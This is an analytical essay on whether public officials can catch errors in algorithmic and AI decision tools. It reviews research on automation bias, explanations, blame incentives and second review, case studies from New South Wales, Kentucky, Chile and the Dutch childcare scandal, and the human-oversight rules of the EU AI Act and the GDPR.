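*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result is given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people did better with an AI than without one (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

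Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended largely on which was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one study in which people used an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

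Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, the technology behind language-model assistants, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the gap to g = −0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some entries may be wrong. But the two reviews have almost no studies in common, which makes their agreement more convincing.

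These averages mean that a remedy can make officials perform better than they did without the tool but still worse than the tool alone. They don't mean that agencies should remove the official, who may weigh things that the experiments did not score. Dividing the work may help. For example, a tool could check the dates on payslips while the caseworker decides whether the claimant had good cause for a late application. The 2024 review found only three experiments that divided tasks in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 review, experiments that divided the work had better results on both comparisons, but they may also have differed in other ways.

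### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation can help an official notice a wrong recommendation by giving her something to check against the file. If a fraud tool flags a claim because of undeclared wages on the March payslip, she can turn to that page, but if the only explanation is that the claim resembles past fraud, she has nothing to look up.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, summarises earlier research on how explanations affect people's reliance on AI advice. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. Other research found that explanations could make people accept more advice even when it was wrong. A fluent explanation for refusing a benefit may therefore lead a caseworker to accept a wrong refusal if checking it means rereading the whole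 file.

The meta-analyses have produced conflicting results on whether explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024. In their 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations (p = 0.002), but the researchers call this result exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The result also measures improvement over working alone, so it may reflect better use of good advice more than detection of bad advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled data from 4,589 participants but compared explained AI support with no support, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

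Explanations may also help people who rely too little on a tool. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made a series of predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. Officials could learn in the same way which cases to leave to the tool. The police experiment, in which explanations had no clear effect on trust, tested only short reasons for single recommendations.

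The drawbacks of explanations include the time officials spend reading them and, sometimes, the accuracy an agency gives up by choosing a model simple enough to explain. A stated confidence level has smaller drawbacks. It can direct an official's attention if it is *calibrated*, meaning that advice given with 95% confidence is right about 95% of the time.

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 80 with 95% confidence and 20 with 60%. It should make about four errors in the larger group and eight in the smaller one. An official who studies only the 20 doubtful cases will see two-thirds of the errors while checking a fifth of the recommendations. The other four errors have a high confidence figure, so she is less likely to question them than if she had seen no figure. If the confidence figures are badly calibrated, she will study the wrong cases.

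Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 meta-analysis that stating the system's confidence made no significant difference. This result is an average over many tasks and displays, and they had too few studies to test whether stated confidence helps in particular combinations of the two. But it gives an agency little reason to expect that adding a confidence percentage to the screen will be enough to help officials notice a wrong recommendation.

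### Writing down an answer first

If a caseworker must record her own answer before she sees the tool's recommendation, she has to read the file first. When the tool disagrees with her, she knows that one of them is wrong. Psychologists call this requirement a *cognitive forcing function*, a device that interrupts automatic acceptance. According to *AI Watchdog*, such devices reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do.

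An experiment in screening job applicants shows the kind of unbiased judgement that an independent first answer could protect. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), people chose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without simulated AI recommendations that favoured particular racial groups. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, as TechRepublic reports in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. With them, participants followed the AI's preference up to 90% of the time. In some conditions with severe bias, even people who rated the AI as poor changed their choices by nearly 50 percentage points.

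Forcing devices can still fail. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study in which three of them did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They had the least effect on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. An official under pressure could also enter a quick guess before seeing the tool's answer, then replace the guess with that answer.

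People can also be reluctant to give up their first answer. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants classified images and could revise their answer if the AI recommended a different one. They knew the AI was 85% accurate. When the researchers gave them a reason to care about how relying on AI reflected on them, they followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points to 78.2%. The researchers roughly estimated that the answers participants kept in place of the AI's were right only about a quarter of the time. An agency that asks officials for a first answer should therefore make that answer easy to change.

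Officials should also be able to answer that they can't tell yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know. When correct answers earned money, participants with AI advice were right more often and, given the choice, asked for the advice much less.

Officials who must record their own answer first have to assess the case in full, which takes most of the time that the tool was supposed to save. A pause takes less time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which users whose trust was above eight out of ten had to wait ten seconds between seeing the AI's advice and making their decision. This reduced over-reliance and made final decisions more accurate. Users whose trust was below five saw a message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds before the advice appeared, but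 this did not reduce their under-reliance. An agency that used the pause would need to know each official's current trust in the tool, and officials may learn to spend the ten seconds on something else.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

The more accurate a tool is, the less reason an official has to check its recommendations. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the tool is wrong in one case in five, she finds an error for every 50 minutes of checking, on average. If the tool is wrong in one case in 25, finding each error takes more than four hours, and if it is wrong in one in 100, nearly 17 hours. Other claimants wait while she checks. With an accurate tool, she also sees so few errors that she may forget what they look like.

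Weaker checking can cancel the benefit of a better tool. Suppose the old tool was wrong in ten cases out of 100 and the official caught eight of the errors, leaving two wrong decisions. The new tool is wrong in only four, but the official now checks less closely and catches one, leaving three. An agency can't judge an upgrade by the tool's accuracy alone, so it should also count the errors its staff catch before and after the change.

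In training with known errors, officials work through past cases in which the tool went wrong, give their answers, and then learn the correct ones. This feedback can help people learn which sources to rely on and how accurate their own judgement is. It could also reduce under-reliance, because an official who sees that she wrongly overrode the tool in seven cases out of ten has a reason to reconsider.

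There is little direct evidence from officials. The bird and hotel-review results suggest that people use advice better when they are skilled at the task. In the Dutch immigration experiment, experienced participants did better than less experienced ones, both with and without a tool. Because these findings concern knowledge of the subject, teaching officials benefit law may help more than teaching them how the model works. Neither finding shows that practising with known errors helps officials notice errors in their ordinary work.

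It is hard to decide how many training cases should contain errors. If half do, so that the session isn't tedious, officials may become too suspicious of a tool that is usually right, or return to their old habits once they notice how rare real errors are. The material goes out of date when the agency changes the model, since the new version may fail in other ways. Training also takes staff time and requires cases whose right answer is known. Some agencies could instead plant known errors in live work, which would test reviewers as well as train them.

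### A second reviewer

A second reviewer may notice a wrong recommendation that the first official missed. If each would miss 30 of 100 wrong recommendations, and they miss them independently, only about nine get past both. But if 20 of the first official's 30 misses can't be detected from the file, for example because a bank statement is missing, the second reviewer can catch at most ten. She will catch fewer if she assumes that the first official has already checked, and the first official may check less carefully because a second review will follow.

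The closest evidence from practitioners is opinion. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), social-service workers who helped design an AI tool worried that junior staff would fail to recognise poor output. One thought that a supervisor should keep reminding them "to not be married to this assessment". A centre director feared that the tool might weaken staff's own ability to make assessments and eventually leave the agency short of supervisors who could review them.

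A reminder of that kind also differs from a second review, because the supervisor may never open the file. A full review roughly doubles the checking time, so an agency could limit it to refusals, where a mistake does the most harm. It could also give the reviewer the file without the tool's recommendation or the first official's decision, because she may otherwise look for reasons to agree with them.

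### Averaging two independent judgements

All the measures so far depend on somebody noticing an error. Choudhary et al. (2023), in *Human AI ensembles*, describe an alternative they call *ensembling*, in which a person and an AI each assess the same case and a rule combines their answers, for example by averaging scores or taking a vote on classifications. They argue that this can help even when neither is clearly more accurate.

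Imagine that a manager and a tool score four job candidates from 0 to 100, and that we know the score each candidate deserves.

| Candidate | Deserved score | Manager | Tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 68 | 59 |
| B | 70 | 78 | 64 | 71 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| D | 70 | 62 | 60 | 61 |

For candidates A and B, the manager's scores are wrong by 9 points on average and the tool's by 7, but in opposite directions, so the combined score is off by only 1 point. For C and D, the manager and the tool both score too low by an average of 9 points, so the combined score is also off by 9.

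More generally, suppose that both make errors of the same typical size, σ, which average out to zero over many cases, and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. The typical error of the average is then

σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2).

If an official and a tool each have a typical error of 10 points, averaging their estimates reduces the error to 7.1 points when their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but only to 9.5 when they are closely related (ρ = 0.8). A tool trained on an office's past hiring decisions is likely to make many of the same errors as the office's managers. An agency would gain more from a slightly less accurate tool that used different evidence.

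Averaging managers' scores with the tool's can also be less accurate than using the better source alone. If managers score minority candidates 8 points too low and the tool scores them 2 points too low, the average is 5 points too low, which is better than the managers' scores but worse than the tool's.

When an official and a tool disagree on a yes-or-no decision, their answers can't be usefully averaged and neither has a majority, so an agency can send the case to a third person. In the earlier example of 100 claims, Official D disagreed with her tool on 30. If a colleague settled all 30 correctly, 90 decisions would be right. The other ten would stay wrong because D and the tool had made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to prompt a review.

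Ensembling saves no time, because an official must still assess every case in full. It also makes the duty to give reasons harder to meet. An official can explain why she gave a candidate 50, but a candidate rejected because her 50 and the system's 68 average 59 may reasonably ask whose judgement the 59 represents.

### Public managers and real job candidates

Keppeler, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making*, studied combined human and AI assessments in hiring for public jobs. Public managers and an AI assessed the profiles of the same real candidates, and the researchers examined the results by gender and ethnicity. They conclude that combining the assessments "may alleviate ethnic biases", but do not claim the same benefit for gender in their summary.

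The published article covers 695 candidates, whereas Keppeler and colleagues' August 2024 draft reported 2,000. The published article describes its analysis as exploratory, and the journal later issued a correction, so results are best quoted from the current text. The study is encouraging because the managers and candidates were real. But it does not show that less ethnic bias in the scores leads to better hiring, which would require evidence of how the people hired did in the job. The result also depends on this AI's bias differing from the managers', and another tool could add to their bias.

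In a second study, a preregistered survey experiment, 538 public managers each made four judgements about using advice. They gave AI advice and human advice equal weight, whereas the Dutch civil servants in the school experiment gave an algorithm less weight than consultants. When the researchers reminded managers that discrimination in hiring is unlawful, the managers may have preferred the AI's advice.

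This experiment measured willingness to use advice, not the ability to recognise bad advice. Giving the two sources equal weight makes sense only if they are about equally accurate. The reminder's effect could even be harmful, because it suggests that some managers see AI as the safer choice for avoiding discrimination, yet in the résumé experiment the AI's recommendations introduced the bias.

### Testing, candour and discretion in New South Wales

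Organisational measures can also reduce the number of errors that officials have to catch. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) examines Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales. The department can issue a garnishee order to take unpaid debts directly from a person's bank account. After it automated these orders, their number rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, and the system did not consider whether a debtor was ill, homeless or otherwise vulnerable. Complaints rose, and the state's Ombudsman questioned whether the practice was legal.

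In 2018 the department introduced a predictive model that uses more than 20 attributes to estimate how closely a debtor resembles people known to be vulnerable. If the resemblance is strong, the model stops automatic collection. A case worker then contacts the person and decides whether to offer an alternative, such as a drug-rehabilitation programme.

The department's developers tested the model by looking for cases where it and an older rule-based system disagreed about whether a debtor was vulnerable. They asked experienced staff what might explain the differences and used the answers to improve the model. They also kept a fixed version in daily use while a second version continued learning in the background. At least every three months they compared the two, and they replaced the fixed version only if the new one was more accurate and still explainable enough. These steps improve the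 advice regardless of what officials think of it.

Managers also adopted what they called "radical honesty" about the model's limits. They discussed its problems with the Ombudsman, legal-aid lawyers and unions, and held fortnightly question sessions for staff. One manager recalled that this honesty at first "took the levels of trust back a little". That may have helped officials make better decisions, since an official who knows where a model is weak can trust it less in those cases. The staff sessions dealt partly with fears about job losses. Answering such fears can make people more willing to use a tool without making them better at finding its mistakes.

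Case workers kept the power to overrule the model in either direction. The department also limited the harm from one kind of error, because a debtor whom the model wrongly flags as vulnerable merely escapes automatic collection. But a vulnerable person whom the model misses can still lose money from her account, and she is harder to find because case workers mainly review people the model has flagged. Smith and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that neither kind of error could disadvantage customers.

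The department's tests found that the model wrongly flagged many people but was very accurate when it judged someone not to be vulnerable. Its reported accuracy of 96% is weak evidence of how many vulnerable people it misses. The department had identified about 46,000 vulnerable people among more than three million customers, or 1.5%. If the test covered all customers, a model that never flagged anyone would have been right about 98% of the time.

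Complaints about garnisheeing fell by 87% after the model was introduced, and the Ombudsman credited the model. But the department had also begun to leave debtors a protected minimum balance in 2016, and it added human oversight of the orders in 2019. The fall is good evidence that the reformed service caused fewer grievances, but it doesn't show how often case workers corrected the model, which Smith and colleagues did not measure. They also held their interviews afterwards, when the government was already presenting the project as an example for others.

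They contrast the New South Wales case with Robodebt, whose leaders also claimed that staff had discretion. In practice, Robodebt staff had instructions to accept the calculations and discourage people from contesting them. The New South Wales government had taught employees how to use discretion where the law gave no answer. For example, they should caution rather than fine a driver who overstayed a paid parking space at a hospital because a medical procedure ran long.

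## How does the prospect of blame affect reliance on a tool?

An official may follow or avoid a tool because of who might blame her if the decision goes wrong, even without instructions like those given to Robodebt staff. The evidence is mixed. Judges in Kentucky became more lenient when a new law gave them a recommendation they could point to, but Americans in two survey experiments did not blame a judge any less for following an algorithm. Blame from managers may matter more to a caseworker than blame from the public, but there is little direct evidence on this.

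### Cover or exposure

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper on AI in government, warns that people can blame machines to avoid blame themselves, and that hard-to-understand systems are particularly useful for this. The legal scholar Harry Surden gives the example of a judge deciding whether to release a defendant with a high risk score. If she releases the defendant, who then commits a crime, critics can cite the score against her, but if she follows the tool's recommendation, she can cite it to defend her decision.

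The opposite claim is that officials who must answer for a decision will avoid a tool they can't explain. A fraud score, for example, doesn't give a caseworker an explanation she could offer to a claimant or a court. The same score might still protect her from blame by a supervisor who trusts the tool, so the protection it offers depends partly on who questions her decision.

### When following is the safer choice

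A calculation shows how blame could lead an official to follow advice she doesn't believe. Let *q* be her estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Let *F* be the blame she expects if she follows the tool and is wrong, and *O* the blame she expects if she overrides it and is wrong. Assume that right decisions bring no blame.

If she follows the tool, her expected blame is *qF*. Overriding is a mistake only if the recommendation was right, so her expected blame for that is (1 − *q*)*O*. An official who only wants to minimise blame follows the tool when

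*qF* < (1 − *q*)*O*, which is the same as *q* < *O* ÷ (*O* + *F*).

| Blame for wrongly following (*F*) | Blame for wrongly overriding (*O*) | She follows if she puts the chance of error below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% |

Suppose an official would get twice as much blame for wrongly overriding a recommendation as for wrongly following it, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that it is wrong. If the blame for wrongly following it counts as 1, her expected blame is 0.6 for following it and 0.8 for overriding it, so she follows advice that she thinks is probably wrong. She hardly trusts the tool, though her decision would look like blind trust. Training her to spot errors would not help, because she already suspects one.

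By the same formula, the prospect of blame can also make an official rely less on a tool. If wrongly following the tool brings twice as much blame as wrongly overriding it, perhaps because she can't explain the tool, she rejects a recommendation that has a 40% chance of being wrong. An observer might call this algorithm aversion, although she thinks the advice is probably right.

Even a correct override can bring an official extra effort and scrutiny. Polish counsellors, for example, had to justify theirs in writing. If wrongly following the tool and wrongly overriding it each bring 1 unit of blame, and every override adds effort and scrutiny equivalent to 0.2 units, an official who wants to minimise the total should override only when she thinks the tool is more than 60% likely to be wrong. Without the added burden, the threshold would be 50%.

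Officials aren't blamed for mistakes that nobody discovers. Suppose every wrongful payment comes to light but only one wrongful refusal in four does, because most claimants don't appeal. If the tool recommends refusal, a caseworker's expected blame for wrongly following it is a quarter of her expected blame for wrongly overriding it, so to minimise blame she would override it only if she thought it more than 80% likely to be wrong. If it recommends payment, the threshold is 20%. She would therefore accept recommendations to refuse more readily than recommendations to pay, even though wrongful refusals may do claimants far more harm.

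Real officials don't calculate like this, and many care about the claimant as well as themselves, so the example is only an illustration.

### Does the public blame judges for following an algorithm?

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested the claim about cover in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. They asked Americans how much they blamed a fictional judge who had granted probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian in another accident. In some versions, the judge had decided without advice. In others, the judge had either followed a recommendation of probation or rejected a recommendation of prison from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

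The first study used two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Respondents blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for deciding without advice, by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. They also blamed the judge about 6 points more for overriding the algorithm. They assigned some blame to the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce the blame they assigned to the judge. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect.

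With an assumed blame score of 60 for the judge who decided alone, these figures give *F* = 69 and *O* = 66 in the formula, and a threshold of 49%. That is almost the same as if blame played no part. The difference in blame between following and overriding was not statistically significant, so the study gives no reason to think that the public's reaction pushes judges in either direction.

The second study, with 1,423 people, again found no reduction in blame for following the algorithm, and the small increases in blame were no longer significant. But when the judge overrode the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts assigned about 33% more blame than those with the least. A judge who expects to answer to people who trust experts could therefore have some reason to follow the algorithm.

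Some respondents seem to have blamed the judge for leaving the decision to the algorithm. One commented that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view explains about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but they warn that the estimate is not very robust, and the extra blame was tiny.

Both studies cover only one kind of mistake, releasing a dangerous person. The researchers could not test blame for jailing someone unnecessarily, because nobody can know what that person would have done if released. Differences in wording between the versions with and without advice may also have affected the answers.

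Experiments elsewhere have produced conflicting results on whether AI reduces blame. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims deservingness*, surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who assigned less blame for errors when AI had made the decision or assisted with it. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, in which respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by a person. They assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself. An agency that buys its software might therefore escape some blame, but this wouldn't necessarily protect the official who uses the software.

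The three studies differ in country, type of error and wording, so it is hard to say which difference matters. They also measure the blame citizens assign, but an official acts on the blame she expects. If a judge shares Surden's view that a risk score will protect her, she may follow it even if voters would blame her just as much.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

A change in Kentucky law lets us see how real judges respond to a recommendation. When police arrested someone, a court employee phoned a judge and described the case, sometimes including a risk level of low, moderate or high. The risk level came from a checklist, mostly about criminal history, that estimated the risk of rearrest or failure to appear in court. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for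 defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override this recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, which received no recommendation. Some of this rise may have been because the new law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. After adjusting for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

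The method of calculating the risk level had not changed, so the recommendation gave most judges no new information about the defendant. Albright argues that it made a visible mistake less damaging to them. If someone committed a crime after release, the judge could say she had followed the state's recommendation.

Suppose a judge loses 10 units of reputation if a defendant she releases commits a crime, and 1 unit on average if she sets money bail, because bail keeps some people in jail. She would waive bail only if the chance of a crime were below 10%. If the tool's recommendation halves her loss from a crime to 5 units, she would waive bail up to a 20% chance. Her decision may therefore change even though her prediction about the defendant stays the same.

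This is stronger evidence than a survey because it concerns real judges and real defendants. But the court records don't measure blame, and judges may instead have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature's wishes, or to avoid giving even a short reason for an override. Even with the rise from 31% to about 46%, judges still required money bail, or refused release, in more than half of the cases where the law recommended leniency.

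More lenient bail did not necessarily mean that fewer people went to jail. A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms using risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools' recommendations. Bail could have become more lenient without reducing incarceration if many of the people released without money bail would have been able to pay it.

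### Could managers create the incentive?

A benefits caseworker has less reason than an elected judge to worry about voters, but her supervisor can criticise her, give her a poor appraisal or check her work more often. These sanctions could push her to follow a tool even if the public assigned blame as it did in the American experiments.

A manager also has different information from the survey respondents, who knew that the judge's decision had led to a death. If the software records overrides, a manager can question every override before anybody knows whether it was right, but she may never learn about the wrong recommendations her staff accepted. The Polish counsellors who feared trouble with their supervisors worked under roughly these conditions.

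*Would I regret being different?* (2025) comes closer to addressing managers' influence, but does not test sanctions. Using AI caused participants more regret than relying on human advice, which supports the claim that people may avoid AI when they feel responsible for the result. Whether superiors or colleagues expected people to use AI made no significant difference. But anticipated regret is a weaker threat than a poor appraisal, and the experiment was not designed to represent public officials.

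Researchers could give supervisors files that describe the same mistake, made by a caseworker who either followed or overrode a tool. The supervisors' proposed sanctions would give values for *F* and *O*. Researchers could separately survey caseworkers about the sanctions they expect, since an unfounded fear can influence them as much as a justified one.

### Nine officials in Chile

For the master's thesis *Of rules and trust*, Galdames (2023) interviewed nine officials at Chile's Institute of Social Services (IPS) in late 2022. They worked with rule-based software that decided whether people were eligible for benefits, such as a payment towards funeral costs. It applied up to 94 conditions, which staff had derived from pension law. Officials reviewed unusual or doubtful results.

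Galdames expected officials who were more aware of their accountability to be less favourable to the software. But the officials described in detail who supervised and audited them, and still liked the software. Some said they couldn't imagine working without it. They also found the frequent audits useful, because the audits gave them confidence that they were doing their work correctly.

Officials shifted responsibility when something went wrong. They blamed pension funds, insurers or the civil registry for sending bad data, and expected the IT division to explain the software. One manager said of such a case, "It is not an error; it is an inconsistency." A supervisor said the branch manager who approved an application was responsible for it, and called signing without looking a "horrible mistake."

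When Galdames asked about sanctions, officials said there were none and described audits as opportunities to improve. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fear of punishment made them follow the software. Another supervisor said that an official who ignored procedure "knows what the consequences could be", and staff may have hesitated to describe their employer as punitive, even in anonymous interviews.

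Galdames suggests that clear accountability may have increased trust in the software, because officials knew somebody was responsible for each part of the process. But nearly all the officials knew they were accountable and viewed the software favourably, so there was almost nobody to compare them with. They may have liked it simply because it saved work. Galdames also acknowledges that accountability and attitudes to the software may be unrelated.

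Few of the nine officials interviewed for the thesis understood how the software worked internally, but they knew the legal rules behind it and could cite them to a claimant. The thesis therefore can't settle what officials do with a tool they cannot explain. Nine interviews at one agency also can't show how common these attitudes are, and the thesis did not compare what the officials said with how they handled wrong results.

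### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, Dutch officials faced little blame for wrongly accusing parents of fraud. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and could later reclaim it. In 2013, news of organised benefit fraud involving people from Bulgaria caused an outcry, and politicians demanded tougher checks. An official who missed a fraudulent claim could expect more criticism than one who was too strict.

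The authority used a predictive model to give applications a risk score, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewers received no information about why an application had scored highly. They would therefore have struggled to explain the selection to a parent or to challenge it.

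The model selected applications for review, but it did not decide whether parents had committed fraud or how much they owed. Officials stopped payments, demanded documents and reclaimed money. They often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, because the authority read the law as all-or-nothing. Some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials also found many of the parents without the model, by investigating childcare agencies they suspected of fraud and then pursuing the agencies' clients.

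A parliamentary committee that reported in December 2020 criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. Parliament had passed the strict law, and the courts had upheld the authority's all-or-nothing reading of it until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned that reading. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, had written in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers did not act on her advice.

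With these incentives, an official might accept a risk flag she thought was probably wrong. Clearing a fraudster could anger politicians, while courts were likely to uphold an accusation against an honest parent. But the official findings don't show how many staff reasoned this way. Some may have believed the parents were dishonest, and others may have thought the law left them no choice.

The people who answered for the scandal were mainly politicians. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, resigned in December 2019. The whole government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, went on to lead the next one. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Data Protection Authority fined it €2.75 million, paid from public funds. These consequences came years after most of the decisions, too late to affect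 how officials treated the parents.

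## Can a human reviewer provide the oversight that the law expects?

Dutch tax officials reviewed applications that a risk model had scored as high-risk, but their review did little to protect the parents who had applied. Lawmakers still rely on human reviewers. EU law now describes what reviewers must be able to do, including staying aware of automation bias, but does not specify how many errors they must catch. In an experiment by the European Commission's researchers, professionals who knew that an AI could discriminate still let it influence them. An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch, but it needs more than the override rate to do so.

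### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, reject that output in any particular case, and stop the system. The reviewer must also be able to remain aware of the risk of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

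Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. A caseworker who understands this bias could still accept a wrong fraud score because she has no time to check it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to choose reviewers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Polish counsellors had the authority to change a profile, but they arguably lacked the support, because they had about five minutes for each interview. However, the Act doesn't define support or mention time, and it leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources.

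Article 26 also requires organisations to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's rights or safety, and tell people when it helps decide their case. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a benefits office, because an appeal or fraud investigation can take longer, and an office that kept logs only for the minimum period would then delete them before learning whether the recommendation was right.

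The Act specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if requiring two reviewers is disproportionate under the law.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set clear standards for when oversight is "effective" or when a reviewer understands a system well enough. Lawmakers have some time to work on this because a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

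### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

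In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, made it much harder for an agency to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody sign each one. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

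The judges disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the banks drew so strongly on the score, the judges held that calculating it was itself a decision under Article 22. They were also concerned that treating only the bank as making a decision would leave a gap in people's protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally didn't have the information to explain it.

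A decision may therefore fall under Article 22 even when an official signs it. Poland's profiling tool looks much like SCHUFA's score in this respect, because counsellors could change a profile but recorded changes were very rare.

The judgment leaves a good deal open, though. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about what banks did with the scores. The judges did not say whether following a score in, for example, 80% of cases would be enough. The case also involved two separate organisations. The argument about a gap in protection is weaker when an agency calculates its own fraud scores, because the agency then has the information a claimant would need.

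An agency that wants to know whether its staff exercise independent judgement should look at refusals separately. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 20 claims and paying 80. Staff accept all 20 refusals but change 20 of the recommended payments. Their overall override rate is 20%, which seems to show independent judgement, but they refused every claim the tool recommended refusing.

If the tool is accurate, even an official who studies every file will agree with nearly all the refusals. To show a court that her review was genuine, the agency would need other evidence that she examined the files.

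### Software that isn't AI

Article 22 concerns automated processing of personal data, whether or not the software is AI, so it can apply to older programs that fall outside the AI Act. The table shows how both laws apply to the four programs in the benefits office.

| Program | AI under the AI Act? | Could Article 22 of the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement calculator | Usually not | Yes, if nobody genuinely reviews the result |
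| Fraud model | Yes | Yes, if staff draw strongly on the score when they stop a payment |
| Visit planner | Unclear | Rarely, because the date of a visit seldom affects a claimant significantly |
| Language-model assistant | Yes | Possibly, if its assessment in effect settles the claim |

Administrative law covers the official decision in all four cases, including any duty to give reasons. It may be the only one of these laws that applies to decisions made with some optimisation tools. A program that plans factory inspections may use no personal data, but a court could still ask the agency to justify its plan. In Italy, an administrative tribunal objected to the unchecked results of the teacher-placement program.

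A benefits office that renamed its fraud model "business rules" would still have the same obligations under the GDPR. But if it replaced the model with hand-written rules, the AI Act's requirements for training and support would probably no longer apply, even if staff accepted the new results just as readily.

### Britain and the United States

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The test therefore depends more on what the reviewer contributed than on whether one was present. Failing it has milder consequences than in the EU, because the Act generally permits significant automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must still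 tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention.

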